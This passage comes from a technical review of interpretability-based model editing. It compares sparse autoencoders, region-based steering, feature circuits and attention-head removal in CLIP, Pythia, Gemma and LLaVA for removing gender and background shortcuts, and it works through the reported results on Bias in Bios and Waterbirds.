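Suppose a unit's activations on three pictures are 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and the other two pairs each have a similarity of 0.1. The score is 0.738 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.75. The equation printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. With that equation, a unit could reach the reported top score of 1.00 only if every picture activated it fully. The researchers must therefore have used a weighted average, as their description also suggests.

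To check the score, people looked at the top pictures for each unit in 1,000 pairs and picked the more focused set. Their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time, but only 55.7% of the time when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1.

The best unit in each layer scored 0.01 without an autoencoder, while the best feature with one scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and dictionary size. The average score rose less, from 0.0135 to between 0.03 and 0.23, so a typical feature still responded to quite varied pictures.

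The comparison also makes the original units look worse than CLIP's neurons probably are. Pach and colleagues took these units from the residual stream and from CLIP's final output, not from the neurons inside the feed-forward layers. Like the entries of BERT's final vector, they do not pass through a function such as ReLU, so there is no particular reason to expect them to match concepts, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Rescaling the activations makes the units look even worse. If an entry ranges from −5 to 5, a value of zero becomes 0.5, so nearly every picture counts towards the score. The study shows that the features are much cleaner than these entries, but not that they are cleaner than the neurons Goh and colleagues described.

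Pach and colleagues then changed single features in the image encoder of LLaVA. Raising a pencil feature while LLaVA wrote a love poem for a blank white picture turned the poem into one about pencils. When they made a knife feature negative, LLaVA's descriptions of a photograph first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, but still included the cutting board and the strawberries. This is closer to what someone editing a network wants than zeroing a mixed neuron, although the evidence for suppression is only a few examples. The knife edit also removed knives altogether, rather than just a link between knives and something else.

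### What sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder does not rebuild the activations perfectly, and a stricter limit on active features makes the reconstruction worse. Pach and colleagues measured this by limiting the average number of active features per picture:

| Active features | Variation explained | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
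| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) found the same conflict in transcoders, a related tool. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features explained at least 65% of the variation, leaving up to 35% unexplained. An editor can keep this remainder by adding only the change in the reconstruction to the original activations, but any part of an unwanted association that lies in the remainder would then survive the edit.

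The number of features per concept also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Turning off one of the eleven would leave most of the concept in place.

Other concepts have no feature at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. About 65% of that autoencoder's features were "dead", meaning none of 10 million tokens activated them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. This is a serious problem for removing associations with small groups of people, whom the training text may seldom mention.

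A feature can also fail to activate on some examples of its own concept. Suppose "bird" has the direction (1, 0) and "gull" has (0, 1). Every gull is a bird, so a gull produces (1, 1). Two features would each need an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours a gull feature that includes "bird", while the bird feature responds to all birds except gulls. Researchers call this absorption, after a 2024 paper by Chanin and colleagues. Turning off the bird feature would leave "bird" in place for gulls.

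The usual checks can miss cases where a concept is present but its feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept was present when its feature was active, but had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. Removing an association by editing a feature requires knowing how often the feature misses the concept, because the edit does nothing on inputs where the feature is inactive.

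### Comparisons with simpler methods

Difference-in-means finds a direction without a dictionary. It works much like Lin and colleagues' steering, but subtracts the average activations on neutral examples instead of those for another label. Wu, Arora and colleagues concluded in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Through the LENS*, using two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. They computed each difference-in-means direction from 72 sentences about the concept and 72 neutral ones. Their sparse autoencoder was VL-SAE, which learns one set of concepts for pictures and text. People rated each output from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the concept and on how fluent it was. The researchers combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean,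 which is low if either rating is low. The median score was 0.31 for the autoencoder and 0.30 for difference-in-means. Writing the concept into the prompt scored 1.43.

The two steering methods therefore did equally badly here, but the test was small, with 20 outputs for each method. The concepts also differed, since the researchers tested the autoencoder on concepts from its own dictionary. When a language model judged steering in the middle of LLaVA, the two methods scored nearly the same on text steered towards concepts found mainly in text (0.416 for the autoencoder and 0.409 for difference-in-means). When the researchers did the same with pictures, the autoencoder scored zero and difference-in-means 0.194.

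The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they need no list of concepts. Difference-in-means works only if someone already knows what to look for and can write examples of it. It can therefore be used on a familiar stereotype, but not to find an association that nobody suspected. These tests also measured how well each method adds a concept to the output, and a method that does this poorly might still be useful for removing one.

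In answer to some of the other objections, Templeton and colleagues suggest that a concept without its own feature may still appear in the reconstruction as a combination of features, much as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But turning off one of those features to remove the concept would also affect every other concept that uses it. They also expect better training to reduce the number of dead features, but that doesn't help someone who wants to turn off one concept now.

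They are also not very worried that features become less specific at low activations, since the largest activations affect the model most. That may be true when a language model writes text, but in CLIP even a weaker activation, such as the East Africa neuron's response to ethnicity, could determine the result of a close classification.

### Regions instead of directions

Kachko and colleagues question whether a concept has to be one direction that means the same thing everywhere in the model's activations. Their method, LENS, divides the activations in a layer into 8,192 overlapping regions. It describes an activation vector in region *k* as

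*x* = *μ*(*k*) + *W*(*k*) *z* + noise

where *μ*(*k*) is the centre of the region, *W*(*k*) contains ten directions that apply only there, and *z* gives the position along each of them. The method also calculates how likely each region is to have produced the vector. A region for polar bears might, for instance, have local directions that separate cubs from adults, without those directions meaning anything in a region for rockets.

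The researchers fitted the regions to activations from captioned photographs, using about equal numbers of text and picture vectors. They call a region mixed if neither text nor picture vectors make up at least 80% of it. In LLaVA, the number of mixed regions rose from 0 in layer 8 to 55 in layer 16 and 472 in layer 29. In Qwen3-VL, it was highest early on, with 464 in layer 9, 61 in layer 18 and 128 in layer 27. Qwen3-VL feeds picture information into several of its early layers, which may explain the difference. Even at the peak, fewer than 6% of the regions were mixed, so an edit to only one region could change a concept in text but not in pictures, or the reverse.

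To steer the model, LENS moves activations part of the way towards the centre of a region:

*x*′ = (1 − *α*) × *x* + *α* × *μ*(*k*)

If *x* is (4, 0), the centre is (0, 2) and *α* is 0.5, the result is (2, 1). Difference-in-means only adds to the original activation, whereas LENS also shrinks it. The researchers tried values of *α* up to 0.8, which leaves only a fifth of the original activation. This shrinking may be one reason LENS steers so strongly, but it could also erase content that an editor wants to keep.

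The researchers steered the positions that hold the picture separately from those that hold the text. In layer 8 of LLaVA, moving the picture positions towards regions found mainly in pictures scored 1.307 out of 2 with the automatic judge, compared with 0.227 for the autoencoder and 0.094 for difference-in-means. Moving the same positions towards regions found mainly in text scored 1.244, and moving the text positions towards picture regions scored 0.921. Concepts can therefore transfer between pictures and text even in a layer with no regions that mix the two.

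These scores are optimistic because the researchers used the best of 15 strengths for each concept, though they gave the other steering methods a similar choice. In the human ratings, LENS had a median of 1.64, ahead of prompting overall, but on LLaVA it scored 1.81, slightly behind prompting at 1.84.

In late layers, LENS was weaker and difference-in-means often beat it on text concepts. Steering only the picture positions mostly failed in these layers in both models. The researchers suspect the model has already moved the visual information elsewhere by then. If so, an edit to the picture positions has to come early, before the association reaches the text.

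LENS also helped match photographs of objects with pictures of their written names. In layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, comparing raw activations found the right match among 1,000 categories 14.9% of the time, and comparing positions within the regions found it 48.6% of the time. In LLaVA, the rate stayed below 5%. A search for the link between an object and its written name could therefore succeed in one model and fail in another.

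Kachko and colleagues gave the models a plain grey picture when they steered picture positions, so they did not test whether LENS can remove a concept shown in a photograph. LENS also does not identify the computations that place an activation in a region. An editor would need to know these computations to cut the link between two concepts while keeping both concepts.

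## Does cutting a circuit remove an unwanted association?

Cutting parts out of a circuit can make a classifier rely much less on an unwanted cue, such as a person's gender or the background of a photograph. In one test, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%, and to 89% after further training. But the tests so far cover narrow classification tasks, and the researchers removed whole features instead of the links between them. On larger models, simpler methods have done about as well.

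### How researchers build and test a circuit

In a concept-level circuit, each node is a feature, and each link shows how much one feature raises or lowers another. Features for feathers and beaks might feed a feature for birds, which feeds the answer "gull". If a feature for waves also feeds that answer, the circuit shows the shortcut, and an editor can try to cut that link and leave the rest alone.

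The first step is to choose the features, which usually come from sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder for each attention layer, each feed-forward layer and each stage of the residual stream in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the researchers included this remainder in the circuit as extra nodes. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the model's behaviour depends on something the features don't capture.

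Next, they estimate how much each feature matters to the output. To study grammar, for example, they compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". A feature's effect is the change in this preference when its activation on the first phrase is replaced with its activation on the second. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they approximate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, much as Schwettmann and colleagues did for neurons. If there is no matching pair of inputs, they estimate the effect of setting the feature to zero.

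The links come from the same kind of estimate. The simplest formula for the link from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × ∂*a*(*t*)/∂*a*(*s*)

where *a* is a feature's activation. Suppose a seabird feature equals ReLU(0.5 × waves + 0.8 × beak − 1), and a picture gives waves an activation of 2 and beak an activation of 1. The seabird feature is then at 0.8. The gradient for waves is 0.5, so the link has a strength of 2 × 0.5 = 1. In fact, zeroing waves would lower the seabird feature by only 0.8, because ReLU stops it at zero. When Marks and colleagues estimate a feature's effect on the output, they reduce such errors by averaging the gradient over ten points between the old activation and the new one. For links, they use only the gradient at the original activation. They also multiply each link by the second feature's effect on the output, and subtract any influence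 that passes through features in between, so as not to count it twice.

Finally, they prune the graph by dropping features and links whose estimated effect is below a threshold. What remains is the circuit, and two tests show how well it accounts for the model's behaviour. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit can produce alone:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

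Here *m*(*M*) is the full model's average score on the task, *m*(*C*) is the score when every node outside the circuit has its average activation, and *m*(∅) is the score when all nodes do. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit:

completeness = (*m*(*M* without *C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the full model scores 4, the fully averaged model 1, the circuit alone 3.4 and the rest of the model 1.6, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.8 and completeness is (1.6 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.2. Completeness is more important for editing. If the rest of the model scored 3.1 instead, completeness would be 0.7, and cutting the circuit would leave most of the behaviour in place.

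On the grammar tasks, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. However, Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of a layer's output or of the residual stream. There is little reason to expect these entries to match concepts, as with those that Pach and colleagues compared with features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be small too.

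Circuits small enough for people to read are also less faithful than these figures suggest. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for one grammar task, which left a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the unexplained remainder of the residual stream also severely disrupted the model, so part of the behaviour depended on nodes that nobody could label.

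A behaviour may also have more than one circuit. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits found for the same picture category, using different samples of pictures, had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the shared part divided by everything in either circuit. At 0.6, two circuits with 100 links each would share 75 and differ in the other 25. Cutting one version may therefore leave an alternative route intact. Even so, steering with these circuits reduced the success of typographic attacks by more than 90%.

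### Guessing a profession from a biography

Marks and colleagues tested whether a person who inspects a classifier's circuit can remove its reliance on gender. They used *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right using either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

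The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over all the words of a biography. The researchers traced a circuit of 67 features that explained its answers on the training data. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed the feature. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to the profession. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and set them to zero, a procedure they call SHIFT. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased biographies with these features still set to zero.

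The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the person's profession, the percentage that matched the person's gender, and the accuracy on the worst of the four groups. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% in the second column.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
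| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features removed, chosen by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Since the four groups are the same size, the first two columns imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the time for female professors and male nurses. It had learned to use gender as a substitute for profession. Removing the features raised accuracy for female professors and male nurses to about 85%, but lowered it for the other two groups to about 93%, so the edit also removed some useful information.

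Retraining raised accuracy to about 95% for male professors and female nurses and to about 91% for the other two groups, even though the training data were as biased as before. With the gender features off, the probe had to tell the two classes apart some other way, most obviously by profession. If strong signs of gender had remained in the activations, the retrained probe could have learned to use them, because gender still predicted the training labels perfectly. It apparently didn't, since its answers matched gender only 52% of the time. But this figure measures only the classifier's answers, so a probe trained to detect gender might still have found it in the activations.

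For the concept bottleneck, which doesn't use a circuit, the researchers listed 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and let the classifier use only how similar a biography's activations were to those of each word. The classifier did well but still relied somewhat on gender, perhaps because the model's activations for words such as "nurse" are associated with women.

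The comparison with neurons is not entirely fair. Marks and colleagues first tried to choose neurons by reading what activated them, but they could interpret almost none. They instead chose 55 neurons by their effect on gender in the balanced data, which people using SHIFT would not have. This should have helped, but removing the neurons still worked much worse than removing features. However, the grammar circuits needed more than ten times as many neurons as features, so removing 55 neurons is probably a weaker edit than removing 55 features.

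The features were also much easier to interpret than the neurons. Raters gave the features that mattered most for the biographies an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a more typical group might have agreed less.

### The same test on larger models

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography test on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on the worst group:

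| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Probe on a few features | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Removing features was not enough in these models, and most of the success came from retraining. In the smaller model, SHIFT reduced the classifier's match with gender to 51.6%, so its predictions no longer followed gender, but its accuracy on professions was only 72.8%. Retraining raised that accuracy to 94.2%.

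The circuit also lost its advantage over simpler methods on Gemma-2-9B, where the concept bottleneck and a probe limited to a few autoencoder features both did slightly better on the worst group than SHIFT with retraining. But the bottleneck requires someone to list the concepts the classifier should use, whereas SHIFT shows people which concepts the classifier is using, including any they hadn't thought of. This may be a better reason to trace a circuit than performance.

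Yin and colleagues also developed a faster method, CircuitLasso. It records the features' activations on many texts and fits a linear regression that predicts later features from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most of the links to zero. On a set of small transformers with known circuits, it was about as accurate as a leading gradient method and three times as fast. For the biographies, the researchers used only the features of a single layer and their links to the classifier's answer. After retraining, accuracy on the worst group reached 92.9% with the smaller Gemma model and 91.5% with the larger one, slightly above SHIFT. Tracing links from layer to layer therefore seems to add little to a good ranking of features in this task.

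The phrase "cutting a circuit" can mislead, because both methods remove features, along with everything else those features contribute. Yin and colleagues found a link that an editor would want to remove while keeping both features it connects. In GPT-2 small, an older language model, this link connects a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They suggested that the two occur together in the training sentences. The researchers deleted links to see how much of the model's behaviour depended on them, but did not try to remove this association. Because the regression uses only activations that occur together, a link may also reflect a shared cause rather than one feature influencing the other.

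### Reading a circuit from the weights of a transcoder

All the links above depend on the examples that researchers run through the model. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues described a way to read many such links from fixed weights instead. They applied it to three vision transformers: CLIP, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and DINO, which learned from pictures without labels or captions.

Their method uses a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate a feed-forward layer. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the vector it receives, a transcoder takes in what enters the feed-forward layer and predicts what comes out, using a small number of active features. A cross-layer transcoder lets features contribute to later layers as well. Its prediction for layer *l* is

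*ŷ*(*l*) = the sum over all layers *k* up to *l* of *D*(*k* → *l*) *z*(*k*)

where *z*(*k*) is the list of feature activations in layer *k*, and *D*(*k* → *l*) is a table of learned weights that determines what those features add to layer *l*. After training, the tables stay the same for every picture.

The strength of the link between two features then follows from these weights:

*w*(*s* → *t*) = (the sum over layers *l* of *d*(*s*, *l*)) · *e*(*t*)

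Here *d*(*s*, *l*) is the vector that feature *s* adds at layer *l*, *e*(*t*) is the vector the transcoder uses to detect feature *t*, and the sum covers the layers between the two features. Suppose a feature for waves adds (0.5, 1) in one layer and (0.5, 0) in the next, for a total of (1, 1). If the vector for detecting seabirds is (2, 1), the link's weight is 2 + 1 = 3.

All the features write to the same residual stream, so two unrelated features can have a large weight between them merely because their directions overlap. If they are hardly ever active together, the link has almost no effect in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

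*ŵ*(*s* → *t*) = *P*(*a*(*s*) > 0 and *a*(*t*) > 0) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

If the features for waves and seabirds have a weight of 3 and are active together in 10% of cases, their corrected weight is 0.3. A piano feature with the same weight to seabirds, but active together with them in only 0.1% of cases, would have a corrected weight of 0.003. The corrected weights therefore depend on the pictures used to count how often features occur together. The researchers describe the resulting circuit as independent of the input, but this is true only of the original weights.

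The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers extract a smaller one for each category. They start with the last-layer features most active on pictures of that category, add the few earlier features most strongly linked to them, and repeat this until no more features qualify.

To check whether these links matter, they chose 50 ImageNet categories, replaced the activations of the ten most strongly linked features for each with their averages, and measured the model's accuracy. They compared the result with removing random features and with rankings based on only one part of the formula:

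| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by uncorrected weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by how often they occur together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by corrected weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The corrected weight found the most important features in all three models, and the difference was large in CLIP. This is good evidence that both parts of the formula are useful. The random control is weaker because the dictionary has 6,144 features and the researchers aimed for only about 35 active at a time. Most randomly chosen features would be inactive on a given picture, so removing them would change little. Random removal also raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so differences of that size may be noise.

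In the graphs, CLIP's strongest links were in its deep layers, DINO's were in its shallow and middle layers, and the ImageNet classifier relied more on links between neighbouring layers. An edit that works on one model may therefore have to be made in a different place in another.

For a single picture, Chen and colleagues calculate each link with the activation-times-gradient formula and sum it over all the picture's patches. In a photograph of a school bus, for example, the links led from colours and textures to wheels and windows, and then to the bus. On CLIP, these circuits outperformed circuits made with sparse autoencoders by an average of 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on completeness. The autoencoders had the same number of features and the same sparsity, so the advantage probably comes from the transcoder's design.

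### What the transcoder leaves out

A transcoder imitates only the feed-forward layers, but information about the background must pass through attention layers to reach the part of CLIP's image encoder that produces the final vector. The weight formula has no term for attention. The gradients may reflect it indirectly, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits mainly show what happens in the feed-forward layers.

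The imitation is also imperfect. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced CLIP's feed-forward outputs with a transcoder's predictions and measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. Replacing the last five layers left accuracy at 80.4%, but replacing all 12 lowered it to 68.9%. A separate transcoder for each layer did about as well, at 70.1%.

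Most of the loss in accuracy came from replacing the outputs for the image patches. When the researchers replaced the outputs only for the class token, an extra token that collects information about the whole picture, accuracy stayed at 80.9% even with all 12 layers replaced. Small errors in how the early layers process patches seem to accumulate. A photograph's background enters the model through those patches, so a circuit may be least reliable for backgrounds, which are where an editor most needs it.

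### Birds on the wrong background

Chen and colleagues tested their circuits as an editing tool on Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that researchers often use to study background shortcuts. Its pictures combine birds from one collection with backgrounds from another (*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, 2022). A classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Each kind can appear over water or over land, which makes four groups. Most of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds fails on the two rarer groups.

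*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the balance between the groups differs in the training and test pictures. Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mixture, which is one reason to report accuracy on the worst group. Some of the labels are also wrong. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. A classifier that correctly recognised them would score lower, including in the group of waterbirds over land.

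Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP's final activations and then looked for features to remove. They traced one circuit from training pictures with water in the background and another from pictures with land. They assumed that features in both circuits recognise birds and that features in only one recognise backgrounds. For example, if the water circuit contained beak, wing and waves, and the land circuit contained beak, wing and bamboo, they would keep beak and wing and replace the activations of waves and bamboo with their averages.

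This rule is automatic once someone has sorted the pictures by background, but it can remove too much. Most training pictures with water show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit. The rule would then remove that feature as part of the background, although webbed feet are one of the best signs of a waterbird.

These are the results for the two groups that the researchers report:

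| Method | Landbirds over land | Waterbirds over land |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Another type of sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder circuit | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The transcoder circuit raised accuracy on waterbirds over land by 23 percentage points and lowered it on landbirds over land by 3. SpLiCE, the next best method, splits CLIP's final vector into a few named concepts, and a person removes those that describe land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". It changes only this vector, whereas the circuit edit also reaches earlier layers. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives the same figures for both the original probe and SpLiCE, so Chen and colleagues may have copied them rather than rerunning the method.

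The random control is stricter here than in the ImageNet test because the researchers chose the random features from highly active ones. Removing them made the shortcut worse, so the gain from cutting the circuit did not come simply from removing active features.

But the random result also shows a problem with reporting only two groups. Accuracy rose to 1.00 on landbirds and fell to 0.22 on waterbirds, as if the edit had mainly made the probe answer "landbird" more often. An edit that made it answer "waterbird" more often would raise accuracy on waterbirds over land and lower it on landbirds over land, even if the probe relied on the background as much as before. The transcoder circuit produced this pattern.

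Accuracy on landbirds over water would settle the question. It should rise if the probe had stopped relying on backgrounds, and fall if the probe had only become more likely to answer "waterbird". Chen and colleagues do not report it, so 0.71 may not be the worst-group accuracy after the edit, because one of the two unreported groups could be lower.

Training methods give a rough idea of what is possible. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* reports 60% accuracy on the rarer groups after ordinary training, and 83% for a method that trains for the group with the lowest accuracy and uses a group label for every training picture. These figures come from a different experiment, so they don't measure exactly how much of the shortcut remained in CLIP.

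The edit changes activations rather than weights, so it works only while the transcoder is attached. Chen and colleagues measured its effect on one trained probe. They did not test whether CLIP's answers to captions such as "a photo of a waterbird" depended less on the background, or whether the written word "sea" in a picture still pushed the answer towards waterbirds.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

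A circuit can show that a classifier uses a feature, but not whether it should. In the biography test, Marks and colleagues judged all 67 features by hand. Some features are harder to judge than "née". A feature for midwifery, for instance, would indicate both a person's profession and their likely gender, so either removing or keeping it could be a mistake.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a language model instead of a person to judge which features are irrelevant. In another version, researchers train a probe to recognise the unwanted signal, such as gender, and remove the features that most affect the probe's output. This saves work, but it requires labels for the signal, and someone must already suspect that the signal is a problem. SHIFT was attractive because it had neither requirement.

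*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers traced circuits for seven ImageNet categories, including hummingbirds and freight cars, and picked one misleading feature in each by hand. Chen and colleagues tried to automate this choice. They looked for features that are strongly linked to a category but rarely active on pictures of it, using pictures from three datasets to avoid the bias of any one. In the ImageNet classifier, this method identified graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier research had found the same two shortcuts, which is encouraging, but these are only two examples.

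The method also conflicts with the correction in the weight formula. The correction reduces large weights between features that rarely occur together, because they are a sign of interference, but the method takes the same pattern as a sign of a shortcut. A feature found this way could reflect either one, and only removing it and measuring the effect would show which.

The method would also miss many background shortcuts. Chen and colleagues classify a feature as causal if it is strongly linked to the category and often active on pictures of that category. Water appears in most photographs of gulls, so a water feature that the model relied on would count as causal and stay in the circuit.

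## Can changes inside CLIP stop it relying on backgrounds and written words?

Changes inside CLIP can make it rely much less on backgrounds and written words, without retraining. Removing the attention heads that encode location from one version of CLIP raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, the test with birds on unusual backgrounds, from 47.7% to 72.9%. Disabling the heads that pass on written text raised accuracy on one set of photographs with misleading words from 54.4% to 71.0%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Neither edit fully solved the problem, and a similar edit had almost no effect on how CLIP handles unsafe content.

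These edits do not require a circuit. The researchers looked for single parts of the model that carry the unwanted information and removed them.

### Removing the heads that encode location

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. CLIP's final image vector is therefore a sum of contributions from all the layers, and the contribution of an attention layer is the sum of those of its heads. Apart from a normalisation step, head *h* contributes

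*c*(*h*) = the sum over all positions *i* of *a*(*h*, *i*) × *P W*(*h*) *z*(*i*)

Here *z*(*i*) is the vector at position *i* when it enters the layer. The attention *a*, the head's weights *W* and the output table *P* are the same as in the formula for a neuron's second-order effect.

The researchers first measured which layers' direct contributions matter. In ViT-L, a version of CLIP with a 24-layer transformer on its image side, they replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward layers with their averages. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same for all but the last four attention layers also made little difference. This left 64 attention heads to examine.

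Each head's contribution is a vector in the space that CLIP uses for both pictures and text, so sentences can describe it. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 3,498 sentences, most of them about general properties of pictures. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the sentence whose match with the head's contribution varies most from picture to picture. It then removes that sentence's direction from the head's contributions and from the other sentences' vectors, and repeats.

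After the algorithm picks a description, it subtracts that description's direction so that the list doesn't fill up with near-synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four pictures are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the candidates are "beach" at (1, 0), "seaside" at (0.8, 0.6) and "red" at (0, 1). The algorithm picks "beach" first because its match with the outputs has the largest variance, 4.5, compared with 3.06 for "seaside" and 0.5 for "red". Subtracting the direction for "beach" lowers the variance for "seaside" to 0.18, so the algorithm picks "red" next.

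Many heads had a clear subject. The top sentences for one head were about colours, those for another were about the number of objects, and those for a third were about letters, such as "A photo with the letter V". Several heads encoded location, with sentences such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" or "Urban park greenery". When the researchers rebuilt the image vector from sixty sentences per head, accuracy on ImageNet was still 72.8%. Other heads had no obvious subject, either because they have none, because the list of sentences did not include it, or because they work only in combination with other heads.

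For Waterbirds, the researchers read the sentences, marked the heads that encode location and replaced their direct contributions with averages. Suppose a picture of a duck in a forest gets +2 towards "waterbird" from the heads for shape, +1 from those for colour and −4 from those for location. The total is −1, so CLIP classifies the picture as "landbird". If the location heads' average contribution over all pictures is zero, the replacement raises the total to +3, and the classification changes to "waterbird".

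The gain depended heavily on the model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L, from 45.6% to 57.5% in the smaller ViT-B, and from 37.2% to only 43.3% in the larger ViT-H. Even after the edit, ViT-H did worse on its worst group than random guessing, which would score 50%.

For comparison, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts. In ViT-L, this gave 57.7%, ten points above the original model. Reporting the best attempt favours the random baseline, so the further 15 points from their own method are good evidence that the choice of heads mattered. In ViT-B, the advantage over random heads was only about five points.

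The edit removes only what the location heads add directly to the final vector. Later layers still receive the heads' output through the residual stream and can pass on some of the background information. An edited model would probably also be worse at recognising places, which Waterbirds does not test.

### Editing part of a head

Removing a whole head also removes anything useful that it contributes. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, therefore split each head into smaller parts, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. It rewrites the head's weight matrix so that the output for an input *x* is

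the sum over all parts *j* of *σ*(*j*) × (*x* · *u*(*j*)) × *v*(*j*)

Each part measures how far the input points along *u*(*j*), multiplies that value by a strength *σ*(*j*), called a singular value, and writes the result along *v*(*j*). Suppose one part of a head writes "sea" with a strength of 3 and another writes "red" with a strength of 2. If both parts measure a value of 1, the head writes 3 units of "sea" and 2 of "red". Setting the first singular value to zero removes "sea" and leaves "red" unchanged, whereas removing the whole head would remove both.

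The last four layers of ViT-L contain 4,096 such parts. The researchers used an algorithm to describe each one with a few terms from ConceptNet, a database of more than a million concepts. The algorithm starts with the closest term, then adds terms that explain what is left of the direction, preferring ones related to those already chosen. The terms for one part included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and those for another included "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "sandiego". The second description is consistent with TextSpan's result, which linked the head containing that part with geographical locations.

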